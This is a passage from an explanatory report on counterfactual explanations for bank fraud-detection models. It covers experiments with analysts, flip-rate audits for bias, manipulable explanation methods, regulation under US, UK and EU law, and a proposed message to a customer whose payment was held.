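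People's preferences also changed with the subject. They preferred counterfactuals with few, small changes when the model classed mushrooms as edible or poisonous, but for predictions of obesity they preferred changes to more varied features and to those the model relied on most. Combining the measures did not reliably predict the ratings. The study could detect only strong relationships, and raters often disagreed, so weaker links may exist. Its participants also judged explanations rather than using them to make decisions. A bank therefore has little reason to assume that its analysts will find the shortest or nearest counterfactual most useful.

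### The missing experiment

A bank could settle the matter with past payments and its own analysts. The experiment needs four arms, all of which show the payment data and the fraud score:

| Arm | Extra panel |
|---|---|
| Control | None |
| Attribution | The six largest SHAP contributions |
| Counterfactual | The nearest realistic change that would have approved the payment, with its limits |
| Placebo | A change in the same format that would not have approved it |

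For the £900 payment, the genuine panel would show that the model would have approved any amount below £1,025 from a known device to a known payee, given the same two earlier payments. The placebo might show a known payee alone as enough for approval. That is false, because z would still be 1.5, but nothing about the panel looks wrong, whereas the irrelevant facts in the 2022 experiment were easy to spot. An analyst who spots a placebo may stop trusting the genuine panels too, so each analyst should get only one kind. Because the payments are past ones, a misleading panel can't harm a customer, but the bank should still warn its analysts that some panels may be wrong, and afterwards tell them which were.

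The test payments should contain the same share of fraud as the bank finds in its review band. Because blocked payments have no known outcome, the sample should come from payments that the bank released at random, and should be drawn only after customers have had enough time to report fraud. Four different analysts should review each payment, one in each arm, so that no arm gets harder cases.

Analysts should work in short blocks, with the arms in random order, so that practice and fatigue affect every arm equally. Before the measured blocks, they should have a training period in which they learn how their decisions turned out. The retailer's analysts said they get such feedback at work and missed it in the experiment.

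The main outcome should be money lost, with the costs fixed before anyone sees the results. A bank's costs differ from a retailer's because a bank may have to refund a victim but loses no goods. The bank should report decision time separately, split into the analyst's time and the time escalations take. It should also compare the arms on payments with misleading scores, meaning frauds near the bottom of the review band and genuine payments near the top, to see whether the advantage that Ibrahim and colleagues found appears with professionals.

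If losses vary as much as they did at the retailer, a trial needs about 3,500 payments in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 9% to 7% at the usual 5% significance level. Four arms make 14,000 reviews, or roughly 230 hours of work at a minute each. Ten analysts could finish in about three working days each, which is little work for a bank that is about to add a panel to every review.

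If genuine counterfactuals beat both the control and the placebo, they are worth the time they take to read. If the placebo does just as well, the benefit came from making analysts pause, and a plain reminder to check the device and the payee would be simpler.

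## What an auditor can and cannot establish

Unlike an analyst deciding on one payment, an auditor has to judge how the bank treats thousands. A single counterfactual is of little use to the auditor because it may reflect something unusual about one payment, and the bank usually chose which counterfactual to show. An auditor who can query the model can make the same change to many payments and count how often the decision flips.

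### Counting flips

A flip-rate audit takes five steps:

1. Draw random samples of flagged and passed payments, separately for each customer segment of interest.
2. Score every payment unchanged and compare the result with the decision in the bank's records.
3. Change one input in every payment, or one linked group such as the amount and the spending totals that include it, and run the payments through the decision system again.
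4. Count the decisions that flip.
5. Repeat with other inputs and compare the segments.

Step 2 reveals when an auditor has the wrong model, such as a copy made before the model was converted for live use.

Suppose the toy bank's auditor samples 200 flagged payments from customers under 25 and 200 from older customers, and gets these results:

| Change | Flips, under 25 | Flips, 25 and over |
|---|---|---|
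| Known device | 120 (60%) | 40 (20%) |
| Known payee | 50 (25%) | 70 (35%) |
| Known device and known payee | 170 (85%) | 130 (65%) |

The toy model has no input for age, and a new device adds 2.0 to z for every customer. The flip rates still differ by age, because switching the device clears a payment only if the device was new and z was below 2.0. More of the younger customers' flagged payments meet both conditions, perhaps because younger customers change phones more often. With 200 payments in each sample, the margin of error is about seven percentage points, so chance doesn't explain the gap.

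Equal-sized samples from each segment are useful for comparing segments, but pooling them gives a misleading figure for the whole bank. If customers under 25 receive a tenth of all flags, switching the device would clear 24% of the bank's flags, not the 40% found in the pooled sample.

Passed payments need much larger samples. The system that Mestre and colleagues describe flags only about one payment in 1,000, so a change that flipped 0.1% of the passed payments would double the number of flags. An auditor who tests 3,000 passed payments and sees no flips can rule out only rates above about 0.1%. The auditor can test fewer payments by sampling more heavily from those that scored just below the threshold, provided they weight the results to match the real mix.

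### Suspect features, cliffs and erratic regions

An auditor may suspect that the model relies on something it shouldn't, such as the language setting of the customer's phone, which roughly indicates nationality. If changing only that setting flips some decisions, the model relied on it for those decisions.

Finding no flips is weaker evidence. The £900 payment stays flagged if only the device or only the payee changes, yet both matter, so the auditor should also test pairs of features. With 87 features there are 3,741 pairs, and testing them all on 400 payments takes about 1.5 million queries. At 49 payments a second, the same system would need about eight and a half hours.

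An auditor can find cliffs, where a small change flips the decision, by moving one feature through its whole range. The model's decisions should flip at many different amounts, since customers differ in their devices, payees and earlier spending. If 200 payments to new payees all flip at exactly £500, the cause is almost certainly a fixed rule. The auditor can then check whether real payments bunch just below £500, which would suggest that somebody has learned the limit. Because prices often end in 99, the fair comparison is with the bunching just below £400 and £600.

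The same sweep exposes erratic regions. If the score never falls as the amount rises, the decision on each payment can change at most once. The toy model has the two quirks described earlier, the extra score for payments under £5 and the gap between £940 and £950, so its decision on the £900 payment changes four times as the amount is varied from £0 to £1,000. Steps of £100 would miss the gap, but steps of £5 would find it, and for 400 payments they need about 80,000 queries, which take less than half an hour.

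### Summarising whole groups

A global counterfactual is a change, or a short list of changes, that would clear many flagged payments. In the example above, "known device" clears 60% of the younger customers' flags. An auditor can build a longer summary by choosing the change that clears the most payments, then the one that clears the most of those remaining, and so on. The summary should give the share each change clears, because a reader will otherwise assume, for example, that "known device" also clears the other 40%.

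Becker, Burkart and colleagues, in *A Step towards Global Counterfactual Explanations*, try to map a model's decisions across all possible inputs. Their program splits the range of every feature in half, which divides the input space into boxes, and queries the model at random points in each box. If all the points get the same decision, the box gets that label. Otherwise the program divides the box again, up to a set depth. It then links neighbouring boxes and finds a counterfactual by moving from a payment's box to the nearest box with the other label.

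The method only needs to query the model, so it would work on a vendor's model. But each round of splitting turns one box into 2^D boxes, where D is the number of features. Becker and colleagues found that computing times became impractical at around 12 to 15 features. At 87 features, the first split alone would create about 10²⁶ boxes. The labels can also be wrong. With six random points per box, the number in their illustration, a box where the model flags 10% of payments would look uniform 53% of the time. An auditor could still use the map for the two or three features that matter most, such as amount and account age, while holding the rest at typical values.

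### A fourfold gap that switching the label cannot show

Suppose the bank's customers belong to two groups, perhaps by nationality. The bank flags 270 of 90,000 genuine payments from group A (0.3%) and 120 of 10,000 from group B (1.2%). The auditor switches the group label on every payment, and no decision changes because the label is not an input to the model.

That test is accurate, and the bank could quote it as proof that group membership plays no part. Yet an honest customer from group B is four times as likely to have a payment stopped. Splitting the payments by account age shows where the gap comes from:

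| Account age | Group A: payments | Flags | Group B: payments | Flags | Flag rate in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under one year | 4,500 | 99 | 5,000 | 110 | 2.2% |
| One year or more | 85,500 | 171 | 5,000 | 10 | 0.2% |
| Total | 90,000 | 270 | 10,000 | 120 | 0.3% and 1.2% |

Accounts of the same age are flagged at the same rate in both groups. But half of group B's payments come from new accounts, compared with 5% of group A's, so the burden of flags falls mostly on group B.

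A flip test on account age, broken down by group, does detect this. Suppose resetting the new accounts to a typical older age brings their flag rate down to 0.2%. Group A then loses 90 of its 270 flags (33%) and group B loses 100 of its 120 (83%), after which both groups have the same rate. The test will understate the effect unless the auditor also changes the features correlated with account age, such as the number of past payments.

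To run that test, an auditor has to think of account age and know who belongs to which group, which a bank may not record. Group B might also differ in ten features that each contribute a little, and then no single flip would explain much of the gap. It is therefore better to compare the groups' false positive rates directly first, then use flip tests to trace the cause.

Even the false positive rates are hard to measure, because the bank rarely learns whether a blocked payment was genuine. If the bank releases one flagged payment in 20 at random, it will identify about 13 of group A's 270 false positives and six of group B's 120. Six cases are too few for a reliable rate, so the auditor would need perhaps ten times as many payments.

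An auditor can't tell whether the gap is justified just by querying the model. If new accounts have far more fraud, using account age may protect customers in both groups. To judge this, the auditor needs fraud outcomes and a comparison with a model trained without account age and set to raise the same number of flags. A flip test can't replace that comparison because a retrained model could recover much of the same information from other features.

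### When the bank chooses the explanation

When a flagged payment has several valid counterfactuals, the bank can show one or all of them, though Becker and colleagues warn that showing all of them may confuse the reader. If the bank shows only one, it may have innocent reasons for its choice. For example, Fernández-Loría and colleagues suggest that the location of a payment may be easier to communicate than the type of purchase.

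A bank that can choose among several valid counterfactuals for a decision can always show the most flattering one, as in Hinns and colleagues' example of the lender that would rather not mention gender. Every explanation would then pass the validity test, and an auditor who read only those explanations would find nothing wrong.

An auditor can compare the bank's explanations with flip rates, the share of flagged payments that a given change would clear. Suppose changing the phone's language would clear 80 of 400 flagged payments (20%), but only four of the bank's 400 explanations (1%) mention language. The difference shows that the explanations are a poor record of what the model relies on, and it gives the auditor a specific question to ask the bank. It doesn't prove bad faith, because the bank's distance measure may rank other changes as closer. For the sampled payments, the auditor should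 ask for every minimal counterfactual. The objection that showing them all could help criminals learn about the system hardly applies to an auditor bound by confidentiality.

### Models trained to mislead

A bank could also train the model itself to mislead an auditor. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, trained models that look fair to an auditor who uses standard counterfactual searches but favour one group.

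Searches that change a payment in small steps are the weak point, because they can stop in different places depending on where they start. This happens in the toy model even without tampering. Suppose the gradient search described earlier runs with λ = 30 and can change only the amount, for payments from a new device to a new payee with £400 of earlier spending. It reduces a £950 payment to £133, which passes, but leaves a £960 payment unchanged and still flagged. Both payments would have passed at any amount under £150. Raising λ to 31 fixes this case, but an auditor comparing the two results at λ = 30 would think that the model treated the customers very differently.

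Slack and colleagues exploited this kind of instability. They trained each model so that a search starting from people's true records found counterfactuals about equally far away for both groups. But for the favoured group, a small fixed adjustment to the record led the search to a much closer counterfactual. In one example, the adjustment included changing a man's age by half a year. An insider who knew the adjustment could offer favoured applicants an easy route to approval, while the auditor saw equal treatment.

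"Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated" (Slack et al., 2021) tests four search methods, including Wachter's and DiCE, on models trained to give a favoured group closer counterfactuals when its inputs are slightly adjusted. On data about loans and violent crime, the adjustment made that group's counterfactuals between two and 20 times closer, and the models were as accurate as ordinary ones. The models were neural networks and the training method relied on gradients, so the experiments don't show that a bank's boosted trees could be manipulated in the same way. Deliberate manipulation also seems less likely in practice than choosing a convenient explanation from several honest counterfactuals, which takes no skill.

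The fairness check that these models passed is weak because it compares how far each group's refused members are from a counterfactual without accounting for how many members the system refused. The bank that flags group B four times as often could easily pass it.

*Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) reports that someone who wants to hide what a model does can manipulate either kind of explanation, so an auditor cannot avoid this risk by switching from counterfactuals to attributions.

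### What the auditor should insist on

Slack and colleagues found that searches became more robust when they added random noise to the starting point, let fewer features change or used a simpler model. An auditor controls the first of these, and can go further:

- **Direct query access.** The auditor should send payments to the decision system and read the results, without the bank's explanation software in between. Replaying logged payments, as in step 2, checks that the audit copy matches the live system.
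- **The auditor's own search.** The auditor should choose the payments, the distance measure and the algorithm, start each search from several points, and repeat it on slightly altered payments. If a £10 difference in the payment changes the answer completely, the search is unreliable there. If the bank hands over its trees, an exact solver avoids the problem.
- **Logged seeds and versions.** Each result needs a record of the model version, thresholds, fixed rules, random seed and number of queries, so that somebody else can reproduce it. The auditor should also pick the seed. Otherwise a bank could run a random search 50 times and keep the result it liked best.

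These safeguards protect against misleading explanations, but not against a bank that gives the auditor a biased selection of payments. The auditor should therefore draw the sample from the full payment log.

### What supervisors expect

American supervisors have reduced what they ask of banks on explainability. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the federal deposit insurer replaced guidance from 2011. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), doesn't mention counterfactuals and mentions "interpretability measures" once, as a practical way to check whether some models are soundly designed when a review of the theory is less useful.

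The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. They write that failing to follow it will not in itself lead to supervisory criticism, though they can still act on unsafe practices or breaches of the law. Their definition of a model excludes fixed rules with no statistical basis, so it would not cover the rule that blocks payments of £500 or more to new payees. An auditor who tests only what the agencies define as a model would miss the abrupt change in outcome at £500.

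The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, also withdrew a 2021 handbook for examiners. According to *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements (BIS) paper by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), that handbook had called for a judgement on whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its use. The OCC also announced in the bulletin that the agencies planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI.

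In November the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework, *Super Intelligence* (2026), titled after the American government's new name for AI. It covers fraud detection among other uses, and its components include testing, documentation and independent challenge. But models that are neither generative nor agentic remain under the April principles, according to a footnote (OCC, 2026), so a boosted-tree fraud model falls under the April guidance. The framework is aimed more at systems such as a language model that triages alerts. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), notes that the framework creates no new supervisory expectations for banks.

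The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out five principles for managing model risk in *SS1/23* (2023). They cover model classification, governance, development, independent validation and ways to limit the risk. The principles apply to any model that informs business decisions, including a vendor's, but only at firms with permission to calculate their own capital requirements using internal models.

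The PRA has also warned that the usual explanation tools are likely to mislead about which features matter. The warning appears in *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), the slides from its October 2025 meeting with 21 firms. SHAP, LIME and partial dependence plots (which trace the average prediction as one feature varies) can mislead because they assume that features are independent. In the PRA's test, some combinations of method and model ranked a feature second when its true rank was 35th.

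The slides don't mention counterfactuals, but their criticism would also apply to counterfactuals if the auditor changed correlated features one at a time. This is a good reason to change linked features together in a flip test. The PRA also considers six months too long between checks for some models that keep recalibrating themselves, so an audit of such a model could soon be out of date.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that the European Banking Authority's 2023 study of machine learning listed counterfactual explanations among the methods surveyed banks were using. The study covered models for setting credit-risk capital, so it is evidence of practice in lending and does not set a requirement for fraud detection.

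Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, who write in a personal capacity and not for the BIS, treat counterfactuals as one of three main ways to explain a complex model after the fact, along with SHAP and LIME. They think counterfactuals may suit ordinary customers better than technical explanations. They also list weaknesses of all such methods, including instability and the lack of an agreed measure of whether an explanation is correct. They suggest that supervisors may need to require several methods together and set standards according to how risky each use is. They also suggest that supervisors may need to accept some less explainable models that perform clearly better, with safeguards such as frequent stability tests and human oversight.

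Of the six national documents reviewed, the two American ones are no longer in force. An auditor who wants flip tests at an American bank would therefore have to justify them as good practice. The bank's own validators could make that case under the April guidance, which describes "effective challenge" as critical analysis by independent experts with the standing to get a model changed.

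## What a flagged customer can be told and can do with it

An auditor can ask the bank for every minimal counterfactual and must keep them confidential. A customer usually gets a one-sentence explanation and cannot query the model. The bank also cannot be sure that the person reading the explanation is the customer.

### How a blocked payment differs from a refused loan

A refused borrower can pay off a debt or wait for a pay rise, then apply again. If the lender's model is sound, the borrower will also be a better risk by then. A flagged customer can't change the payment that was flagged. The tenant tried to send £900 from a new phone to a new payee, and the counterfactual with a known device and a known payee describes a different payment. The tenant could try to make that payment next week, but acting on such advice can trigger another flag, as it did when the customer sent £1 first.

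The tenant only needs to prove that the payment was genuine, and the proof is not in the payment record. Nothing the tenant tells the bank will change the score, so an analyst has to override the flag.

An identity check gives the analyst information that the model lacked. Suppose that 95% of genuine customers and 5% of thieves would pass one. Of every 100 flags in the system that Mestre and colleagues describe, 71 are frauds and 29 are false positives. About 28 of the genuine customers and four of the thieves would pass, so about 89% of the payments that passed would be genuine, compared with 29% of all flagged payments. A counterfactual can't separate the two groups, because the thief and the tenant get the same one.

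An identity check cannot detect that a criminal has tricked the real customer into paying, because the real customer will pass it. The bank therefore has to ask what the payment is for as well.

An explanation can still help a customer see that somebody else made the payment, or learn which of the bank's doubts to answer on the phone. It may also expose a mistake in the bank's data.

### The sample message for disputes

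Mestre and colleagues propose a sample message for disputes that tells the customer the payment would have gone through if it had been under £120 and the merchant had been in the customer's registered country.

Some honest customers would find this useful. Someone on holiday in Portugal can see that the bank flagged the payment partly because of its location, and can ring to say where they are. Someone who moved abroad last year may realise that the bank still has their old address, and correcting it would help with later payments too. Someone who has bought nothing abroad will suspect that a thief has the card, though naming the merchant and country in the message would make this much clearer.

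The message is useless as advice, because the customer cannot turn a £300 hotel bill in Lisbon into a £119 bill at home. The customer may also mistake £120 for a fixed limit below which the bank will not flag any payment at home. In the toy model, a payment from a new device to a new payee passes below £150, but only if the customer has made two earlier payments that total £400. If the same £400 came from five earlier payments, the bank would flag a £119 payment (z = 1.38).

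The message also discloses an exact amount, so a thief could learn the limit after one failed payment. Finding it by trial would take several failed payments, and each could raise the velocity features or prompt the bank to freeze the account. Sending the message only in disputes reduces this risk, since a thief has less reason than a customer to open a dispute, but a thief who has taken over an account could still open one.

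Mestre and colleagues gave counterfactuals their top usability rating without measuring usability, so the rating does not settle any of this. Their calculation also erases a difference between methods. Counterfactuals start with a user score of 5.0, and showing similar past payments starts with 4.6. The researchers multiply both scores by 1.10, because the system blocks payments without human approval, and then cap them at 5, so both methods end with a score of 5.

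### How people act on explanations

The best evidence on how people act on an explanation comes from *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025). It reports three experiments, each with about 100 online workers in the analysis. The workers played careers advisers to students whom a company had refused an internship. Each student's CV rated four skills from zero to five stars, and a simple weighted model decided who got in. The advisers chose up to four courses, each worth one star, and tried to get the student accepted in as few semesters as possible.

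The advisers saw an explanation of the refusal, presented as feedback from the hiring manager. A counterfactual showed star ratings that would have won the place. Reason codes listed the three most important skills in order. Neither the model nor the explanation accounted for the timetable. In some tasks the recommended courses fitted into two semesters, and in others they took three when a different choice would have taken two.

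| Experiment | Explanation | Students accepted | Semesters, advice fits timetable | Semesters, advice does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One counterfactual | 78.5% | 2.00 | 2.90 |
| 1 | Reason codes | 77.2% | 2.08 | 2.47 |
| 2 | Feature attribution | 81.0% | 2.09 | 2.62 |
| 2 | Reason codes | 79.2% | 2.06 | 2.52 |
| 3 | Two counterfactuals | 88.1% | 2.00 | 2.95 |
| 3 | Reason codes | 72.3% | 2.01 | 2.36 |

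Two counterfactuals got significantly more students accepted than reason codes did, by about 16 percentage points, but a single counterfactual did not. When the advice clashed with the timetable, plans made with one or two counterfactuals were slower than those made with reason codes. Successful plans took either two or three semesters, so with an average of 2.90, only about one in ten took the faster route, compared with about half of those made with reason codes. Most advisers copied the counterfactual, while those with reason codes more often considered the student's deadline.

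In some tasks in the third experiment, only one of the two counterfactuals fit into two semesters. Advisers usually picked that one, and their plans averaged 2.13 semesters, compared with 2.34 with reason codes.

About three-quarters of the advisers in each experiment preferred the more detailed explanation to reason codes, even in the first, where reason codes did as well or better on most measures. Fraud analysts' preferences also did not match how much the explanations helped them.

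The timetable has a parallel in payments, where the bank doesn't know that the tenant has sold the old laptop or that the landlord wants the deposit by Friday. A customer told that the phone and the payee were new can look for a way round both, perhaps by going to a branch, but one told that a known device would have helped may spend the afternoon looking for the laptop. The parallel is loose because the advisers were planning a new application for somebody else, while the tenant is trying to get a payment through.

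Researchers usually show the nearest counterfactual because they assume people will find it easiest to act on. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, tested this with 20 online workers. Each compared pairs of counterfactuals for 20 refused loan applications, and they chose the nearer one in 63.8% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

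That figure comes only from pairs in which ordinary distance and a second measure disagreed, so it does not mean that the nearest counterfactual suits about two-thirds of people. The second measure multiplied each change by the researchers' own estimate of how hard it was to make, and people followed it only 36% of the time. Participants also disagreed with each other. One ranked improving a credit score as the second-easiest change, and another ranked it as the hardest.

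The researchers then ran a two-day study with 41 people. They used each person's choices to estimate how hard that person found each change and how large a change they would accept. A model that used both estimates predicted people's preferences 84% of the time. A bank can't question each customer this way before explaining a blocked payment, but it can avoid prescribing a change. A tenant who owes £900 will reject any counterfactual that cuts the amount, however close it is to the original payment.

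### What the law entitles a customer to know

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply when a decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. A bank that relies on a contract or consent must let the person give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Article 15 entitles them to their data and, for such decisions, to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

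Mestre and colleagues link their sample message to Article 22(3), but the duty to provide the information in it comes from Articles 13 to 15. Article 22(3) covers the customer's right to reach a human and contest the result. A bank that gives the customer no way to reply has not complied with Article 22(3), however good its counterfactual is.

The leading judgment is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The assessment company told her it had given certain data equal weight, and the score it sent her suggested very good credit. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought she should receive the formula, the value given to each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value.

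The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a formula alone nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. The company also had to explain why the result it sent her differed from the one that led to the refusal. A bank's explanation may therefore be inadequate if it is drawn from a surrogate or a later version of the model.

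The Court then said the Austrian court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), likewise says this "could" be appropriate. The judgment therefore supports counterfactuals as one acceptable form of explanation, but a bank may choose another.

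Article 22 covers a blocked payment only if the decision is solely automated and has a significant effect on the customer. If an analyst really decides what happens to a payment in the review band, the decision is not solely automated. That is harder to claim if the analyst nearly always follows the score, because in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment the Court treated a credit score itself as the decision where a lender relied heavily on it. The €10 contract suggests that decisions about small sums can have a significant effect. A declined lunch payment probably would not, but a blocked deposit that makes somebody lose a flat might. The GDPR's introductory text also lists fraud prevention as a purpose for which a country may authorise automated decisions by law, and the safeguards would then come from that law.

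A company normally has a month to answer a request under Article 15, so the tenant might not get a full explanation until weeks after losing the flat.

The EU's AI Act adds little for this customer. Its list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but excludes systems that detect financial fraud, according to the trade body Leaseurope. The Act's right to an explanation of individual decisions covers only systems on that list. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council amended the Act with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), partly because technical standards were late. The rules for the listed systems now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. A borrower refused by a credit model therefore stands to gain protections that a customer with a blocked payment does not.

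The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR. Companies can now make significant decisions automatically on most legal grounds, with tighter conditions for sensitive data such as health records. They must still tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, get a human to intervene, and contest it. British courts need not follow the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, though they may take it into account.

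### What payment law requires

Payment law is more useful to the tenant because it applies at the time of the payment, whether or not a machine made the decision. The EU's current rules come from its second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), which Britain copied into its Payment Services Regulations 2017 and extended in 2024. A new EU regulation will replace much of PSD2.

| What happened | Rules | What the payer's bank must tell the payer |
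|---|---|---|
| The bank refuses a payment | PSD2 and the UK regulations | That it refused, the reasons if possible, and how to correct factual mistakes |
| The bank blocks a card or online access on suspicion of fraud | PSD2 and the UK regulations | That it has done so and why, unless this would compromise security |
| The bank delays a transfer it suspects is the result of fraud by someone other than the payer | UK, since October 2024 | The reasons, and what it needs from the payer in order to decide |
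| The payee's name does not match the account | New EU regulation | That it has refused the payment |
| The payee's bank withholds an instant transfer | New EU regulation | That the money did not arrive because of fraud prevention |

Under all the rules in force, the bank must stay silent where another law forbids it to speak. The UK allows a delay of up to four business days. The table's entry on mismatched names comes from the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, and its entry on instant transfers comes from a summary by the software vendor Finologee.

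The new regulation is not yet law. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that EU governments adopted it by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October. A parliamentary committee approved it on 1 December, and the final vote is due on 14 December, according to *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (The Portugal Brief, 2026). The Italian news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reports that the regulation's measures will apply 18 to 21 months after publication, so not before mid-2028.

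None of these rules requires a counterfactual. A reason such as "the payment came from a phone we did not recognise" would probably satisfy them. The British rule on delays comes closest to what the tenant needs, because it requires the bank to ask for the information that would resolve the case.

### Reasons for saying less

Banks often cite money-laundering law as the reason for saying nothing, but its bans on disclosure protect reports and investigations and do not stop a bank from telling a customer that a payment came from an unfamiliar phone. Under Britain's Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, bank staff commit an offence if they reveal that somebody has reported a suspicion of money laundering and the disclosure is likely to prejudice an investigation. EU law likewise forbids banks to tell customers that they have sent such a report or are about to.

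A detailed explanation is riskier when the bank suspects the account holder, for example of receiving stolen money for somebody else, because it could reveal that suspicion. Silence could reveal it too if the bank explains every other held payment. The bank can reduce this risk by using the same short wording for all held payments and never mentioning reports of suspicious activity, though its lawyers would have to decide on individual cases.

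The risk of helping thieves depends on what the bank discloses.

| Information | Use to an honest customer | Use to a thief |
|---|---|---|
| The payment's amount, time and payee | Shows whether they made it | None, since the thief made it |
| Which facts raised doubts | Shows what to explain or correct | Some, though much of it is easy to guess |
| Exact limits on amounts or counts | Little, since the payment is past | Shows how far to go next time |
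| The score and the threshold | Almost none | Shows whether a change has helped |

The sample message from Mestre and colleagues discloses an exact limit, which belongs to the third row, and leaves out the information in the first row, which is useful and harmless. The table also suggests why a bank should be wary of giving several counterfactuals, even though this led to more acceptances in the internship experiment. Upadhyay and colleagues note that someone who collects enough counterfactuals can game a model or even reconstruct its rule.

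In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court rejected an Austrian law that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would expose a trade secret. A company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer sees. The Court did not consider the risk that an explanation might help thieves. A bank could argue that the safety of its other customers should also be weighed, and the GDPR lets countries restrict these rights by law to prevent crime. But any such restriction must be necessary and proportionate, and the Court stressed that balancing rights should not leave the customer with no information at all. It seems easy to defend keeping limits and thresholds secret under these rules, but harder to defend refusing to mention the new phone.

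### A better message for the £900 payment

The person who made the payment may be a thief, so the bank should not put the explanation on the payment screen. It can use the screen to say that it has paused the payment and contacted the account holder. The bank then sends the message below to contact details it held well before the payment, not to the app on the new phone.

1. *On Monday at 2.14 pm we paused a payment of £900 from your account to A. Morgan.* A customer who didn't make the payment will recognise this at once. A thief learns nothing new from it.

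2. *The money is still in your account.* Customers will worry about this first, and it may stop them from ringing the landlord to ask whether the deposit has arrived.

3. *Our automated checks paused it because it was a large payment, from a phone we had not seen before, to someone you had not paid before.* This gives the reasons that payment law asks for. It mentions the amount, which had the largest SHAP contribution, without giving a limit. It does not call the payment "unusually large for you", because the toy model has no input for the customer's usual payments, so that would be false.

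4. *A payment of this size would have gone through if we had recognised both the phone and the payee.* This is the counterfactual, which also passed the retraining test. "Both" is there to stop the tenant from assuming that the old laptop alone would be enough. An Explanation Card would add the earlier payments on which it depends, but those details belong in a fuller reply.

5. *If you did not make this payment, ring us now on the number on the back of your card.* The message has no link and no phone number of its own, because criminals often pose as banks, and customers should get used to finding the number themselves.

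6. *If you did make it, ring the same number by 5 pm on Friday and tell us about the phone and the payment, so that a member of staff can decide whether to release it.* The customer learns what to do, by when and who will decide. Friday is the fourth business day after Monday, the longest delay that British law allows. Staff should still check identity in some way that does not depend on the message, because a thief who intercepted it would know which questions to expect.

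7. *If anyone has asked you to make this payment or given you new account details, first check with them on a number you already had.* This prompts the call to the real landlord, which might prevent a scam.

8. *Please do not send the payment again in the meantime.* If the bank's windows count blocked attempts, a second £900 from the same phone would raise z from 3.0 to 4.4. If the bank released both payments, the landlord would get £1,800.

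9. *You can also ask us to correct your details, explain the decision more fully or have somebody reconsider it.* This covers the rights to correct data and contest decisions. It also gives a customer who suspects a mistake, such as an old address, a way to put it right.

The fourth sentence is the most doubtful. It gives customers a true counterfactual, and a court might welcome it, but a tenant who rings the bank may do just as well without it. It also gives a thief who sees the message slightly more information than the third sentence does. A bank could test whether it helps by leaving it out for a random half of customers. The system that Mestre and colleagues describe flags about 1,140 genuine payments a day, or nearly 16,000 in two weeks. If about 80% of those customers got their payment released within a day, about 6,400 in each group would give the usual 80% chance of detecting a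 difference of two percentage points in that rate. The bank should also compare the frauds that its staff released by mistake in each group, and drop the sentence if it does not help honest customers.
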